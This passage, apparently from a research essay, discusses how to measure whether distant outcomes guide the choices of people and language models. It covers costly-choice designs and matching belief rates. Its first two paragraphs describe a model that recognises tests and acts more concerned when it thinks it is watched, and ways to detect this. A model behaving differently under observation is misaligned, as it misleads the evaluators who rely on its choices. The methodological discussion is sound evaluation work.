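Choices are also poor evidence if the agent makes them to win the examiner's approval. People give more when someone is watching, and a language model may recognise a test from the wording of the prompt. Subtracting what the agent gives up for a useless seal removes motives that are the same in both conditions, such as wanting a thank-you card that arrives either way. It doesn't remove the wish for approval if the agent expects approval only when the distant benefit is real. Such an agent will do the extra work for the seal that helps and skip it for the useless one. Its choice then depends on what it believes about the year 3000, so *s*(*d*) is above zero even though the agent wants only the examiner's approval.

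Making the choice more expensive helps with people, since few will pay a month's wages to impress a researcher. It is less clear that this helps with a model whose developers have rewarded it for good answers. A better check is to vary whether the agent believes it is being observed. If the distant effect changes its choices by 20 points when it thinks someone will read them and by 2 points when it thinks nobody will, most of the apparent concern is a display for the reader. Hiding the choice inside ordinary work has a similar purpose. Neither method works on an agent that always suspects a test, because its choices show only how it behaves when it is suspicious.

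### The conclusion that survives

The argument for measuring choices holds in a narrower form. To show that an outcome at some distance guides an agent, researchers need a choice that requires the agent to give something up and that changes when they remove the outcome. The agent must also believe that its choice can affect the outcome, and removing the outcome must not remove a nearer reward too. Statements of concern can't replace such a choice, because people and models can make them whatever guides their behavior.

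An agent's choice is good evidence that a distant outcome guides it if the choice changes when that outcome does. An unchanged choice is evidence of indifference only if the agent had a way to affect the outcome, believed it would work, and could make the sacrifice it required. When the agent had no such option, researchers have to rely on its statements and on how it acts on nearer outcomes, and they should report the result as a prediction of what it would do if it had one.

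### Comparing people with language models

A comparison between people and models should give both the same test, because it is easy to bias by accident. A model that writes "I would give $100" to withdraw a tonne of carbon seems more generous than the residents of Mannheim, half of whom would pay nothing, but only the residents were spending money. Both could, for instance, choose between converting 40 temperatures and converting 80, then do the work, with the same distant benefit present in one condition and absent in the other.

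A list with forty more conversions takes a person about a quarter of an hour of dull work, but it isn't obvious how much of a burden it is for a model. Researchers could get round this by comparing each agent's concern for distant outcomes with its own concern for near ones. Suppose that people do the longer list half the time if it protects one village's well in 10 years, or 50 villages' wells in 1,000 years. A model does it half the time for 4 villages in 10 years or 200 in 1,000. The model does the extra work only for larger numbers of villages, but both need 50 times as many villages at 1,000 years as at 10, so distance reduces their concern equally. This comparison works only if agents respond to the number of villages, which people often hardly do, so it would be wise to keep the numbers small and check that they affect the choices.

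People and the model also have to be matched on whether they believe the distant benefit is real. For example, 80% of the people might believe in it, while the model might treat the offer as real in 40% of its runs. If the benefit raises the share doing the longer list by 12 points among the people and 6 points in the model, and has no effect where it isn't believed, then the effect where it is believed is 15 points for both. Reporting only the 12 and the 6 would make the people look twice as concerned. Both should also get the same hints, so an instruction to consider future generations should go to both or to neither.

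Two hundred people's answers also differ from two hundred runs of one model. A modest effect among people may come from a minority whom the benefit persuades every time, whereas in a single model it means that the same agent chooses differently from run to run. Researchers could give each person the choice several times and test several models, then compare how much individuals vary in each group before comparing the averages.
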